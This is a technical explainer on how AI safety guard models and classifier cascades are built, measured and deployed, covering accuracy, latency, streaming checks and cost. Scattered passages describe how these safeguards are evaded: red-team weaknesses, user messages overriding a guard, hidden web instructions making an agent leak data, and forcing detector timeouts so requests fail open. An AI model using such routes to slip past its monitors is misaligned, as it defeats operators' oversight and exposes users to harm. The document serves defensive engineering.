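In live use, a program puts the conversation into a fixed template and sends it to the guard. The template in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the task, the safety policy and its categories, followed by the conversation and the required output format. When the guard is checking an answer, the template also explains what counts as a refusal. The guard then predicts the next token, as any language model does, but its training has made the permitted labels by far the most likely continuations.

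IBM's Granite Guardian answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a particular risk is present. A program can also use the probabilities of these two words to compute a score. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" a probability of 0.60, the risk score is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60) ≈ 0.33.

The operator can move the threshold to flag this text or let it through. *Granite Guardian* also lets users define their own risks, but they must test these definitions and keep to the prescribed template.

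Qwen3Guard outputs a verdict, a refusal label and a category of harm. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, extracts these labels from the guard's output with a simple pattern-matching program.

Borderline examples for Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label were scarce, so the Qwen team created more. It split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one was stricter than the other. Each pair then classified the half it had not been trained on, and the team labelled the texts on which the two models disagreed "controversial". An operator can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode) without retraining the guard.

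Astroware AI released HaloGuard 1.0 in July 2026, in versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its training data comes from a written "constitution" with 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model wrote harmful prompts and harmless counterparts that use much the same vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson is paired with one about investigating fires. This should train the guard to classify prompts by the user's intent rather than by words like "accelerant". The guard reads only prompts, and each of its 75 labels combines a verdict with a category.

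### How accurate are the open guard models?

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and *HaloGuard 1.0* use the same seven sets of test prompts, so readers can compare their F1 scores. The Qwen report also uses seven sets of answers.

| Guard model | Parameters | Average F1, prompts | Average F1, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 67.5 |
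| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, better mode for each test | 0.6 billion | 88.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, better mode for each test | 4 billion | 89.3 | 83.7 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 billion | 90.9 | Reads prompts only |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 92.1 | Reads prompts only |

The largest guard scores lowest and some of the smallest score highest, so training data seems to matter more than size here. However, the developers of both top families ran the comparison themselves.

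The Qwen averages are also somewhat inflated, because the team chose strict or loose mode separately for each test after seeing the results, whereas an operator has to choose one mode in advance. With either mode fixed, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages about 86. HaloGuard's table uses only Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which gives HaloGuard a lead of 6.5 points at that size. The lead is 2.8 points against the better mode for each test.

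The two modes differ only in how they treat "controversial" texts, but the choice matters so much because the tests define harm differently. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation test, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis test. An operator therefore learns more from a small test set labelled under its own policy than from a difference of a few points in average score.

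F1 is also a poor measure of how many harmless requests a guard would refuse. On the English tests, the smaller HaloGuard flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists the larger version's false positive rate as 3.5% in one table and 4.7% in another.

The false positive rate is much higher on Astroware's own multilingual test. The smaller version flags 22.1% of harmless English prompts and the larger one flags 16.1%, although both miss only 0.3% of the harmful ones. For the Indic languages in the test, the smaller version flags 68.5% of harmless prompts, even though Astroware balanced the training data to stop the guard from associating unfamiliar scripts with harm.

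HaloGuard's results on the seven public tests may also overstate how well it would work for an operator, because its training prompts imitate the style of existing collections, including the training portions of some benchmarks. Astroware excluded the test portions, but an operator's users may write very differently from the prompts in these collections.

Astroware argues that the tests make its guard look worse than it is. Its reviewers examined 1,420 errors and decided that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. For example, "Tell me a joke about men" was labeled "harmful". With corrected labels, the smaller guard's miss rate falls from 9.5% to 3.1%. Many of these corrections sound sensible, but the reviewers applied the same Astroware constitution that had shaped the guard's training, so an independent review could easily produce a smaller correction. The review barely changed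 the false positive rate, because the reviewers agreed with the benchmark on 97% of the false alarms.

Guards with similar F1 scores can differ widely in how many false alarms they raise. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) report in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* that their 4-billion-parameter guard has almost the same F1 as the best open guard but raises less than half as many false alarms. They work for Exstill, which is designing a chip to run such models, so this result also needs an independent test.

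Long inputs are difficult for guard models too. HaloGuard trained on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens. For longer texts, Astroware proposes overlapping windows and flags the whole text if the guard flags any one of them. A 10,000-token text needs about four windows of 4,096 tokens. If the guard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless windows, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag

1 − (1 − 0.043)⁴ ≈ 16%

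of harmless texts of that length. The mistakes are probably not independent, because the windows overlap and share a subject, so the real figure may be lower. This is the same difficulty that DeepMind had when it took the maximum over a long prompt.

### Guards that read the policy each time

A conventional classifier learns a safety policy only through examples that people have labelled under it, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. Guard models with a policy in their template are not necessarily much more flexible, because they were trained to apply one particular policy. Qwen3Guard, for instance, was trained on 1.19 million labelled examples.

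OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the operator's own policy as input with each text and writes its reasoning before its verdict. A gaming forum could write a policy against discussing cheats, test it on some posts and correct an ambiguous sentence the same afternoon. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or fast-changing harms, subtle subjects, and operators with too few examples to train a classifier.

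OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained with reinforcement learning to match human experts' judgments. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in real use.

These models still have difficulty following a written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gives the model several policies at once and counts a text as correct only if every label is right.

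| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without extra training for this task | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without extra training for this task | 32.1% |

These scores are less alarming than they look. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time, assuming independent mistakes. The extra training for this task helped much more than the larger size did.

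On ordinary moderation tests, a small trained classifier can match or beat a large reasoning guard. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard has an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's moderation test and 79.3 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. The smallest HaloGuard scores 83.7 and 83.5. The comparison is rough because the developers ran their tests separately, and OpenAI used a short handwritten policy for ToxicChat. A policy closer to ToxicChat's own definition of toxicity might have raised the score. But for a stable policy with plenty of examples, little in these figures justifies the expense of a reasoning guard.

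The extra computation comes from the extra tokens. Suppose an exchange has 500 tokens, the policy has 2,000 and the guard writes 500 tokens of reasoning. The guard processes 3,000 tokens, six times as many as a classifier that reads only the exchange. The operator can store the computation for the policy and reuse it, but the guard must still write new reasoning for each exchange.

The reasoning is useful for finding out why a policy gives unexpected verdicts, but OpenAI warns that it may contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. A reasoning guard is also a language model that follows instructions, and some of the text it reads comes from people who want to get past it. In one OpenAI test, where user messages tried to override the operator's instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b kept to those instructions 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was based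 on. OpenAI tested it as a chatbot, which is not its intended use, so the figure may differ when it classifies text. An operator should still test whether users can override the guard's instructions before relying on it to block answers.

### Prompt, answer or whole exchange

A detector that reads only the prompt can stop a harmful answer before the model writes any of it, but it has to predict whether that answer will be harmful. A detector that reads only the answer can miss harm that depends on the prompt. For example, "Yes, that amount is enough" could be about flour or poison, so an exchange classifier reads the prompt and answer together.

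Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for prompts and a smaller one for answers. In tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the company found harmful exchanges that got past both, some because the answer looked harmless without the prompt. It replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5. This classifier checks the prompt first. As the model writes its answer, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the prompt, reusing its computation on the text it has already read. Anthropic didn't need a special training method, because its existing prompt classifier also worked well on exchanges.

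Anthropic then asked testers to break both systems. It recorded a high-risk weakness when a single method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Test queries | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |

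The rate fell by about half, but the new rate is based on only two weaknesses. At the old rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 queries. If both systems were equally weak and every query had the same chance of success, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the new system about a quarter of the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Anthropic doesn't expect this to have affected the comparison much.

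There is stronger evidence for the improvement. Two later Anthropic systems also read whole exchanges, and testers found six weaknesses in 767,000 queries to them, or 0.0078 per thousand. Those systems differed in other ways too, so reading whole exchanges may not fully explain the low rate. The new classifier refused fewer requests in production, 0.038% compared with 0.073%, so its better result did not come from refusing more. It needed about 50% more computation because a model the size of Haiku now had to read the answers as well.

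A probe can take the prompt into account without extra computation, because the main model's activations as it writes an answer depend on everything it has read so far, including the prompt. Anthropic's probe uses these activations throughout the answer. DeepMind tested its probes only on prompts, so its error rates don't show how well the probes would detect harm in the answer.

A company that builds its product on another company's model usually can't add a probe because it can't read the model's activations. It can still run its own guard model on the text. HaloGuard would check only the prompts, so the company would need something else to catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. Qwen3Guard can judge an answer together with the conversation that led to it.

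## Must the user wait for the verdict?

An operator can run a live check before the model starts, in parallel with the model, on the answer as it streams, or after the user has the answer. The timing determines how long the user waits and how much harmful text can reach them before the verdict. The last column below lists what can get through even if the detector makes no mistakes.

| Timing | What the user waits for | Computation wasted after a flag | What can slip through |
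|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model starts | The whole check | None | Harm that appears only in the answer |
| In parallel with the model | Only the part of the check that outlasts the model's own start | The model's work so far | Harm that appears only in the answer, and anything the service sends out before the verdict |
| As the answer streams | Each piece of text until the detector clears it, if the service holds text back | The answer so far | Text that the service shows before checking it |
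| After delivery | Nothing | The whole answer | The whole answer |

### Before the model or alongside it

Suppose a prompt check takes 60 milliseconds and the main model needs 400 milliseconds to produce its first token. The user waits

60 + 400 = 460 ms if the check runs first, and

max(60, 400) = 400 ms if both start together.

A check that runs in parallel with the model adds no delay as long as it finishes before the first token. A 900-millisecond check would make the user wait 1,300 milliseconds if run in series and 900 if run in parallel.

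Running the detector and the model at the same time wastes little computation. After 60 milliseconds the model has done about 15% of the work before its first token, and this work is wasted only if the detector flags the prompt. If it flags 1 prompt in 100, the waste is about 0.15% of that work. The share rises during an attack, when many prompts are harmful, so an operator might then prefer to check prompts first.

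The parallel design is safe only if nothing leaves the service before the verdict. Until then, the program must hold back any words the model has written and stop it from using any tool that changes something.

### Holding back a streamed answer

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. If a detector had to read the complete answer first, a user would wait 20 seconds for 1,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second. The service can instead release the answer in chunks, which gives

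delay before the first words = chunk size / writing speed + time for one check.

Not counting the time each check takes, 200-token chunks delay the first words by 4 seconds and 20-token chunks by 0.4 seconds. But using the smaller chunks raises the number of checks for the 1,000-token answer from 5 to 50.

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding guardrails to a model, uses chunks of 200 tokens by default. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the detector also rereads the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk so it can check sentences that cross the boundary. This overlap adds more computation when chunks are small. With 20-token chunks and the same overlap, the detector reads 70 tokens to check 20 new ones, so it reads the whole answer about 3.5 times, compared with about 1.25 times for the default chunks.

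By default, the toolkit sends each chunk to the user before checking it. It still waits for the chunk to fill, which takes 4 seconds for 200 tokens at 50 tokens per second. If the check finds harm, the stream ends with an error, but the user already has the whole chunk, or about 150 words. Sending the chunk first saves only the time for the check, which might be 60 milliseconds out of 4,060. An operator with a fast detector would usually do better to turn this setting off, so that chunks the detector flags never reach the user.

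NVIDIA's low-latency example configuration shows text in 50-token chunks before checking it, while its safety-first example checks 300-token chunks before showing them. At the same writing speed, the first words would appear after 1 second in the low-latency configuration and 6 seconds in the safety-first one.

### A verdict for every token

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks every token as the main model writes it, rather than checking the answer in chunks. It has two small classifiers on top of its last layer, one for the prompt and one for the answer. A program sends the prompt to the guard and the main model at the same time and can stop the conversation if the guard flags the prompt. The program then passes each new token of the answer to the guard, which labels the text so far as safe, controversial or unsafe.

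To train the answer classifier, the Qwen team needed to know where in each answer the harm began, but its labels applied only to whole answers. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team cut off each harmful answer after each token in turn and had several models continue it. A token counted as harmful if the ordinary Qwen3Guard flagged at least 85% of these continuations and a larger model agreed that the text was already unsafe at that point. The second condition matters because a model may continue even a harmless opening with something harmful. The team took the first token that met both conditions as the start of the harm.

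Frequent verdicts also create more chances for a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) notes that streaming guards generally count an answer as unsafe if they flag it at any point. If a guard wrongly flags 1 harmless token in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 63% of harmless 1,000-token answers. Qwen3Guard requires two flagged tokens in a row, which would reduce this to about 0.1%. In practice the improvement is probably much smaller, because neighbouring tokens share context and the guard is likely to misjudge them together.

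Qwen3Guard's streaming version scores about two points lower than the ordinary one on tests with English answers, because it has to judge unfinished text. The drop can be larger on other tests. For the smallest model, average F1 on multilingual prompts falls from 74.8 to 64.4. *Kelp* (2025) describes a rival streaming guard that needs labels only for whole answers. It reports a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard's streaming version on most tests, but Kelp's developers ran the comparison.

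Human labellers marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and Qwen3Guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. When the text also included the model's thinking, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 cases. At 50 tokens per second, 128 tokens take about 2.6 seconds to generate. A service that shows every token immediately will therefore sometimes show the start of a harmful passage.

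A short buffer can prevent much of this. The Qwen team combined its guard with a method called CARE, which holds back 40 tokens at a time. If the guard flags them, CARE deletes them and makes the model try again, up to five times. On the mostly harmful prompts from the reinforcement-learning experiment, this raised the share of safe answers from 47.5% to 85.7% in direct mode and from 43.8% to 72.0% in thinking mode, with Qwen3-235B as the judge. Retraining the model with the hybrid reward instead gave 86.5% and 83.4%, respectively. The retries delayed answers by an average of 70 tokens in direct mode and 101 in thinking mode, or 1.4 and 2 seconds at 50 tokens per second. Ordinary traffic would need far fewer retries.

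An ordinary guard can also check a stream, but it may have to reread the answer from the start at each check. If it checks after every 32 tokens, it reads 32 tokens, then 64, then 96, and so on, for a total of 16,896 tokens on a 1,024-token answer. The streaming version reads each token once. A guard that stores its computation for the text it has already read, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, also avoids most of this extra work.

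### Checking after the user has the answer

A check that runs after the response is delivered doesn't delay it, so the detector can be slow. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner, its internal reasoning guard, this way and can still intervene if the guard detects unsafe content.

How much an intervention helps depends on the harm. If a model writes an abusive post for a public forum, deleting it after ten seconds spares nearly everyone who would have read it. If the model explains how to make a poison, the user can copy the answer before it disappears. A late verdict can still end the conversation before the user asks for the next step, which a review of the logs a day later can't do.

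### How long does a verdict take?

A small classifier is fast because it only processes the text. A guard model also generates a verdict, and the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each token it generates.

*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) timed both kinds on an Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020. Manohararajah and Thangarasa timed two small language models on the much newer B300. Their company, Exstill, is promoting a rival chip it has not yet built, so they have an interest in making the GPU look slow. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models for a guardrail that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents.

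| Model | Parameters | Measured by | Time for one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard | 147 million | Minko and colleagues, A100 | 20 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | Minko and colleagues, A100 | 51 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | Minko and colleagues, A100 | 744 ms |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | Manohararajah and Thangarasa, B300 | 26.8 ms |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Manohararajah and Thangarasa, B300 | 39.0 ms |
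| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | Pal and colleagues, Uber's servers | 81 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Pal and colleagues, Uber's servers | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion, 3 billion active | Pal and colleagues, Uber's servers | 95 ms |

The B300 figures cover the time to write a 14-token verdict and exclude the time to read the exchange, so a complete check would take longer. But Manohararajah and Thangarasa used standard serving software without tuning it, and better software might make the GPU faster.

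A guard's size alone doesn't reliably predict its speed. WildGuard took about 15 times as long as the slightly larger YuFeng-XGuard on the same kind of GPU, probably because its verdicts are longer, though the serving software may also matter. At the speed measured for Qwen3-4B, a guard that wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before its verdict would need about 1.4 seconds. If the reasoning is only needed to explain the verdict, the guard can write the label first. In *Protect* (2025), the service acts on the label immediately and records the explanation when it arrives.

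Uber wanted its checks to take less than 100 milliseconds, because both the prompt check and the answer check hold up the exchange. Network delays ruled out models that OpenAI or Anthropic host. The fastest local model, Qwen2.5-3B, approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token and approved at least 99% of legitimate requests. It took 95 milliseconds but let through 15% of a general set of attacks, compared with 7% for a model that took 150 milliseconds.

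### Why the slowest checks matter

The typical time for one check on an idle GPU is a poor predictor of the wait on a busy service, so operators also measure the 99th percentile, the time that only the slowest 1% of checks exceed. When Minko and colleagues put GLiNER Guard under load with one kind of serving software, the median wait was 570 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 1,700 milliseconds.

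Long waits are partly due to batching. GLiNER Guard handled 51 requests per second one at a time, with a wait of 20 milliseconds. With batches of up to 64 and faster serving software, throughput rose nearly fourfold to 193.6 requests per second, but the median wait rose 24-fold to 480 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile was 900 milliseconds. A 480-millisecond check takes longer than the main model's 400 milliseconds, so the user would still have to wait even if the two ran in parallel.

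Language models show the same tradeoff. In a test with longer texts, Manohararajah and Thangarasa increased the number of users on one B300 from 1 to 16. Total output rose from 445 to 2,346 tokens per second, but a 14-token verdict would have taken 89 milliseconds instead of 30. *SLIM* (2026) finds that as batches grow, throughput levels off well before the GPU's memory is full, while the wait keeps growing.

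Waits become much longer once requests arrive faster than the server can process them. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) compared two programs for serving language models at 1.68 requests per second. One completed 1.66 per second and the other 1.58. This small shortfall made the slower program's median wait for a first token 10.3 times as long. In a simple queue, a server that falls behind by 0.1 requests per second has 60 requests waiting after ten minutes, and a new request waits about 38 seconds.

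Waits can vary widely even under steady traffic. In *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), one serving program's 95th-percentile wait was 7.1 times its median when requests were evenly spaced, apparently because of how the program grouped them. A repeat on other hardware found a smaller ratio.

Checking a stream more often also makes it more likely that at least one check will be slow. If 1% of checks are slow and the delays are independent, the chance is 5% with 5 checks and 39% with 50. The user may not notice a pause in the middle of an answer if they still have text to read, but a slow first check delays the whole answer.

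### Calling several detectors

A service with several detectors needs a program to call them in the right order and act on their verdicts. Misiura, Xu and Dahlem (2025), in *Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator*, describe one such program, an orchestrator that Red Hat developed with IBM Research. Each detector runs on its own server, and the orchestrator sends it text over the network.

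For one exchange, the orchestrator works as follows.

1. It sends the user's prompt to the input detectors. A separate program can first split a long prompt into pieces that fit the detector.
2. If a score is above the threshold, which is 0.5 in the example configuration, the user gets a warning and the main model never receives the prompt.
3. Otherwise, the orchestrator sends the prompt to the main model.
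4. It sends the model's answer to the output detectors and gives the user either the answer or a warning.

The example uses IBM's hate detector on both the prompt and the answer. The operator can replace the detector or run more copies of it without changing the main model. Simple pattern matchers for data such as card numbers can run next to the orchestrator.

Every detector in a sequence adds to the delay. If three detectors take 20, 40 and 60 milliseconds, the user waits 120 milliseconds when the program calls them one after another, but only 60 when it calls them together. The NeMo toolkit has a setting for running output checks in parallel. Calling them together wastes computation when the first detector would have blocked the text, because the other two run anyway.

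More servers also mean more failures. If each of five detector servers works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five work only 99.5% of the time, so at least one is down for about seven minutes a day.

### Answer anyway or refuse?

Detectors can fail under load. Minko and colleagues also tested GLiNER2, the general-purpose model their guard is based on, and 12.95% of its requests failed or timed out with one kind of serving software. None failed with the other two kinds, so the software probably caused the failures. Operators also usually set a time limit for each check and count any check that exceeds it as a failure.

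If the detector returns no verdict, the service must either answer anyway (fail open) or refuse (fail closed). Suppose the service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the detector fails on 1% of all exchanges. If the service fails closed, it refuses about 100,000 harmless requests a day. If it fails open, it answers about one harmful request a day without a check. For mild harms such as rude language, failing open is clearly better.

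This calculation assumes that failures are unrelated to the prompts. But an attacker can overload the detector with very long prompts, or repeat a request until a check fails. At a failure rate of 12.95%, repeating the request would take about eight attempts on average. A service that tries to prevent help with weapons should therefore fail closed, at least on subjects where one answer could do serious damage.

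The orchestrator has less drastic options in between, such as retrying the check on another server or using a small classifier until the main detector recovers. If it answers without a verdict, it can flag the exchange for a detector to check later. A service that checks streamed chunks can also pause the answer instead of ending it.

### Before an agent acts

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, such as sending an email, paying a bill or deleting the only copy of a file. A check before such an action has to block, meaning the tool can't run until the verdict arrives. If a payment takes 50 milliseconds and a parallel check takes 200, the payment goes through before the detector returns a verdict.

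Checking only the user's request and the final answer doesn't solve this. Uber's guardrail works that way, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't inspect the actions in between. If hidden instructions on a web page made an agent send private data to a stranger, the final check might block the agent's report, but it could not undo the leak.

Making an agent wait for a verdict before each action usually adds little delay, because agents spend much longer writing. Manohararajah and Thangarasa replayed a banking task in which an agent took 11 turns and wrote 21,081 tokens, mostly reasoning. The writing took 45.3 seconds on a B300. A 39-millisecond verdict before each of 11 actions would add 0.43 seconds, or about 1%. The actual delay would be longer, since the agent's context grew to 68,000 tokens and the guard would need time to read the relevant parts. Running the check while the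 agent writes would save little time, because no tool can run until the agent has finished writing the instruction for it.

Some actions can start before the detector reaches a verdict. An agent can read a local file while the detector is still working, as long as it waits for the verdict before using the contents in an action that matters. Opening a web page is riskier, because the address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Operators can also make some actions reversible, for example by saving an email as a draft or holding a payment for a few minutes, so that a slower detector or a person has time to stop them. If the detector fails before an action that nobody can undo, the agent should wait.

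## How do cascades cut the cost of checking everything?

Nearly all live traffic is harmless, and a detector that uses little compute can recognise most of it as harmless. In a cascade, this detector checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate detector that uses more compute. Developers use the same arrangement on training data when they put a blocklist in front of a classifier.

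The first stage can raise far more false alarms than a guardrail that blocks answers by itself, because it passes flagged exchanges to the second stage instead of refusing them. A user whose harmless question is passed on still gets an answer, perhaps after a short delay.

### The cost formula

The average cost of checking one exchange is

average cost = cost of the first stage + escalation rate × cost of the second stage.

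Every exchange pays the first cost, including those that go on to the second stage.

Anthropic's first cascade is a convenient test of the formula. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, its first stage cost about a third as much as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange,

average cost = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units, and

first stage's share = 0.333 / 0.433 ≈ 77%,

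which is the share that Anthropic reports. The cascade costs less than half as much as running the second stage on everything, but most of the remaining cost comes from the cheap detector. Halving the escalation rate would only lower the average from 0.433 to 0.383. Even with no escalation at all, the saving could not exceed a factor of three.

A probe removes this limit because it adds almost no computation. In Anthropic's later production system, a probe replaces the small classifier and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The first term is then close to zero, so the average computation is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of 0.433. Anthropic also reports a roughly eightfold reduction.

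### Anthropic's figures from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's original 2025 guardrail ran separate prompt and answer classifiers on all traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this guardrail added 23.7% overhead and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. For the 2026 paper, Anthropic built a version of that design and compared it with three newer systems.

| System | Computation, previous generation = 100 | Live traffic refused |
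|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade: small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system: probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The headline claim in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a 40-fold reduction in cost relative to the single exchange classifier, the most expensive system in the paper's table. The production system is about 29 times cheaper than the previous generation. The paper also mentions a 100-fold reduction, but that comes from a test on stored attacks, compared with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 that read every exchange. At the 5.5% escalation rate in live traffic, the saving over that baseline would be about 18-fold.

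Cascading accounts for only part of the saving. The two-stage system was 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier, but its second stage was a newer model with a more efficient pipeline, which was 3 times cheaper by itself. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3, and the gap may be due to rounding.

Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1% if the production system checked the traffic of Claude Opus 4. This fits the other numbers, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. The percentage would probably be higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the system actually guarded, because it is cheaper to run than Opus 4.

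Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals caused by the 2025 system. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged during a month of shadow deployment, when it scored live traffic without acting on the results. The rebuilt version of the old design refused 0.073%, so a fairer estimate of the drop is about a third. The production system also flagged slightly more than the two systems before it, although the traffic may have differed.

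In a service with 10 million exchanges a day, the production system would escalate about 550,000 and flag about 5,000. The second stage therefore clears about 99% of what the probe finds suspicious. It doesn't simply overrule the probe, because the final score combines both logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.7, which leans towards harmless. If the probe gives 6 instead, the result is 1.5, which leans towards harmful despite the classifier's negative score.

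### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

In Anthropic's production system, a high probe score only sends an exchange to the second stage. In the cascade from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the probe alone classifies a prompt as harmless if its score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if its score is above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges only the prompts in between.

To choose the thresholds, the team started from a policy that sends every prompt to Gemini. It then let the probe classify prompts at the two ends of the score range, marking the lowest-scoring ones as harmless and the highest-scoring ones as attacks. At each step, the team expanded the probe's share at whichever end added less error per Gemini call avoided. The error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

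A cascade can do better than its second stage alone, because the probe is sometimes right where Gemini is wrong. When the cascade sent 8% of cases to Gemini, its error was lower than either detector's alone, but sending more cases eventually made the results worse. Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, gave worse results than pairing it with Flash at every cost level.

Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash alone at roughly 1/50 of its cost. By the formula, consulting Flash on 8% of cases would cost about 1/12 as much as consulting it every time, since the probe costs almost nothing. A cost of 1/50 implies an escalation rate of about 2%. The 8% and 1/50 figures may come from different threshold settings, or the escalated prompts may be much shorter than average.

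The error bars are wide, and they overlap for most of the settings. The team also drew its cost curve from the test data, which could make the best settings look slightly better than they are. It is safer to conclude that the cascade roughly matches Flash at a small fraction of the cost than that it beats Flash.

### OpenAI's topic filters

OpenAI gives the first stage an easier task. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall decide whether a text is about the subject. Safety Reasoner, the company's internal reasoning guard, then reviews the texts they flag.

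A topic filter may catch some attacks that a small harm classifier would miss, because a request about growing a virus is still about biology even when the user claims to be writing a novel. But the filter also escalates many homework questions. The escalation rate depends on how popular the subject is, and each escalation takes a lot of compute if the second stage writes out its reasoning.

A reasoning guard with a 2,000-token policy may process 3,000 tokens to check a 500-token exchange. If the guard has 20 billion parameters and the main model has 30 billion, the guard uses 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per exchange, four times the main model's 3 × 10¹³. Escalating 5% of exchanges to the guard adds 20% to the main model's computation, or about 7% if the operator stores the computation for the policy and reuses it.

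Even with these filters, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute in some launches. If the other 84% all went to running the guarded models, the overhead would be about 19%. The difference between this and Anthropic's 1% is weak evidence of which cascade is more efficient, because Anthropic's figure covers a guardrail against one group of weapons, while OpenAI's reasoner covers many subjects and also checks images and video as they are generated. OpenAI also chose to use a lot of compute at launch, when its policies are strictest.

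### What the second stage never sees

As in Anthropic's two-step filter for training data, the second stage can't catch harm that the first has missed. If the first stage escalates a share r₁ of harmful exchanges and the second stage flags a share r₂ of those,

recall of the cascade = r₁ × r₂.

If the first stage flags 90% of harmful text and the second catches 95% of what the first flags, the cascade catches 85.5% of the harmful text. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 90%. If the first stage can also block text by itself, as DeepMind's can, the harmful text it blocks also counts as caught, but the cascade still misses any that the first stage wrongly clears.

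*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how bad this can get. Its cascade, GuardChain, screens prompts for jailbreaks in three stages.

1. A pattern filter looks for known attack phrases and takes less than a millisecond.
2. LightGBM, a classifier made of many small decision trees, runs on an ordinary processor. It reads mainly word and letter-sequence frequencies, which give more weight to terms that are common in the prompt but rare elsewhere.
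3. Mamba, a neural network with 130 million parameters, runs on a GPU.

LightGBM scores each prompt from 0 to 1. GuardChain blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and passes the rest to Mamba.

To test the cascade on familiar attacks, Majhi and colleagues mixed nine public prompt collections and split them at random into training and test sets. The pattern filter settled 18% of the test prompts, LightGBM settled 80%, and the remaining 2% reached the GPU. The cascade's F1 was 0.911, which they describe as near-peak accuracy, but LightGBM alone scored 0.968 on the same prompts.

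The pattern filter is the most likely cause of this loss, since no later stage can reverse its blocks. F1 had already dropped to 0.909 when the team put the filter in front of LightGBM, before adding Mamba. On prompts disguised with misspellings and invisible characters, the filter decided fewer than 5% of cases, and F1 fell much less, from 0.948 to 0.942. A low-compute first stage can therefore do damage by blocking prompts too readily, not only by clearing them too readily.

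To see how the cascade handled unfamiliar attacks, the team trained LightGBM on four of the collections and tested the cascade on the other five, which contained 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts.

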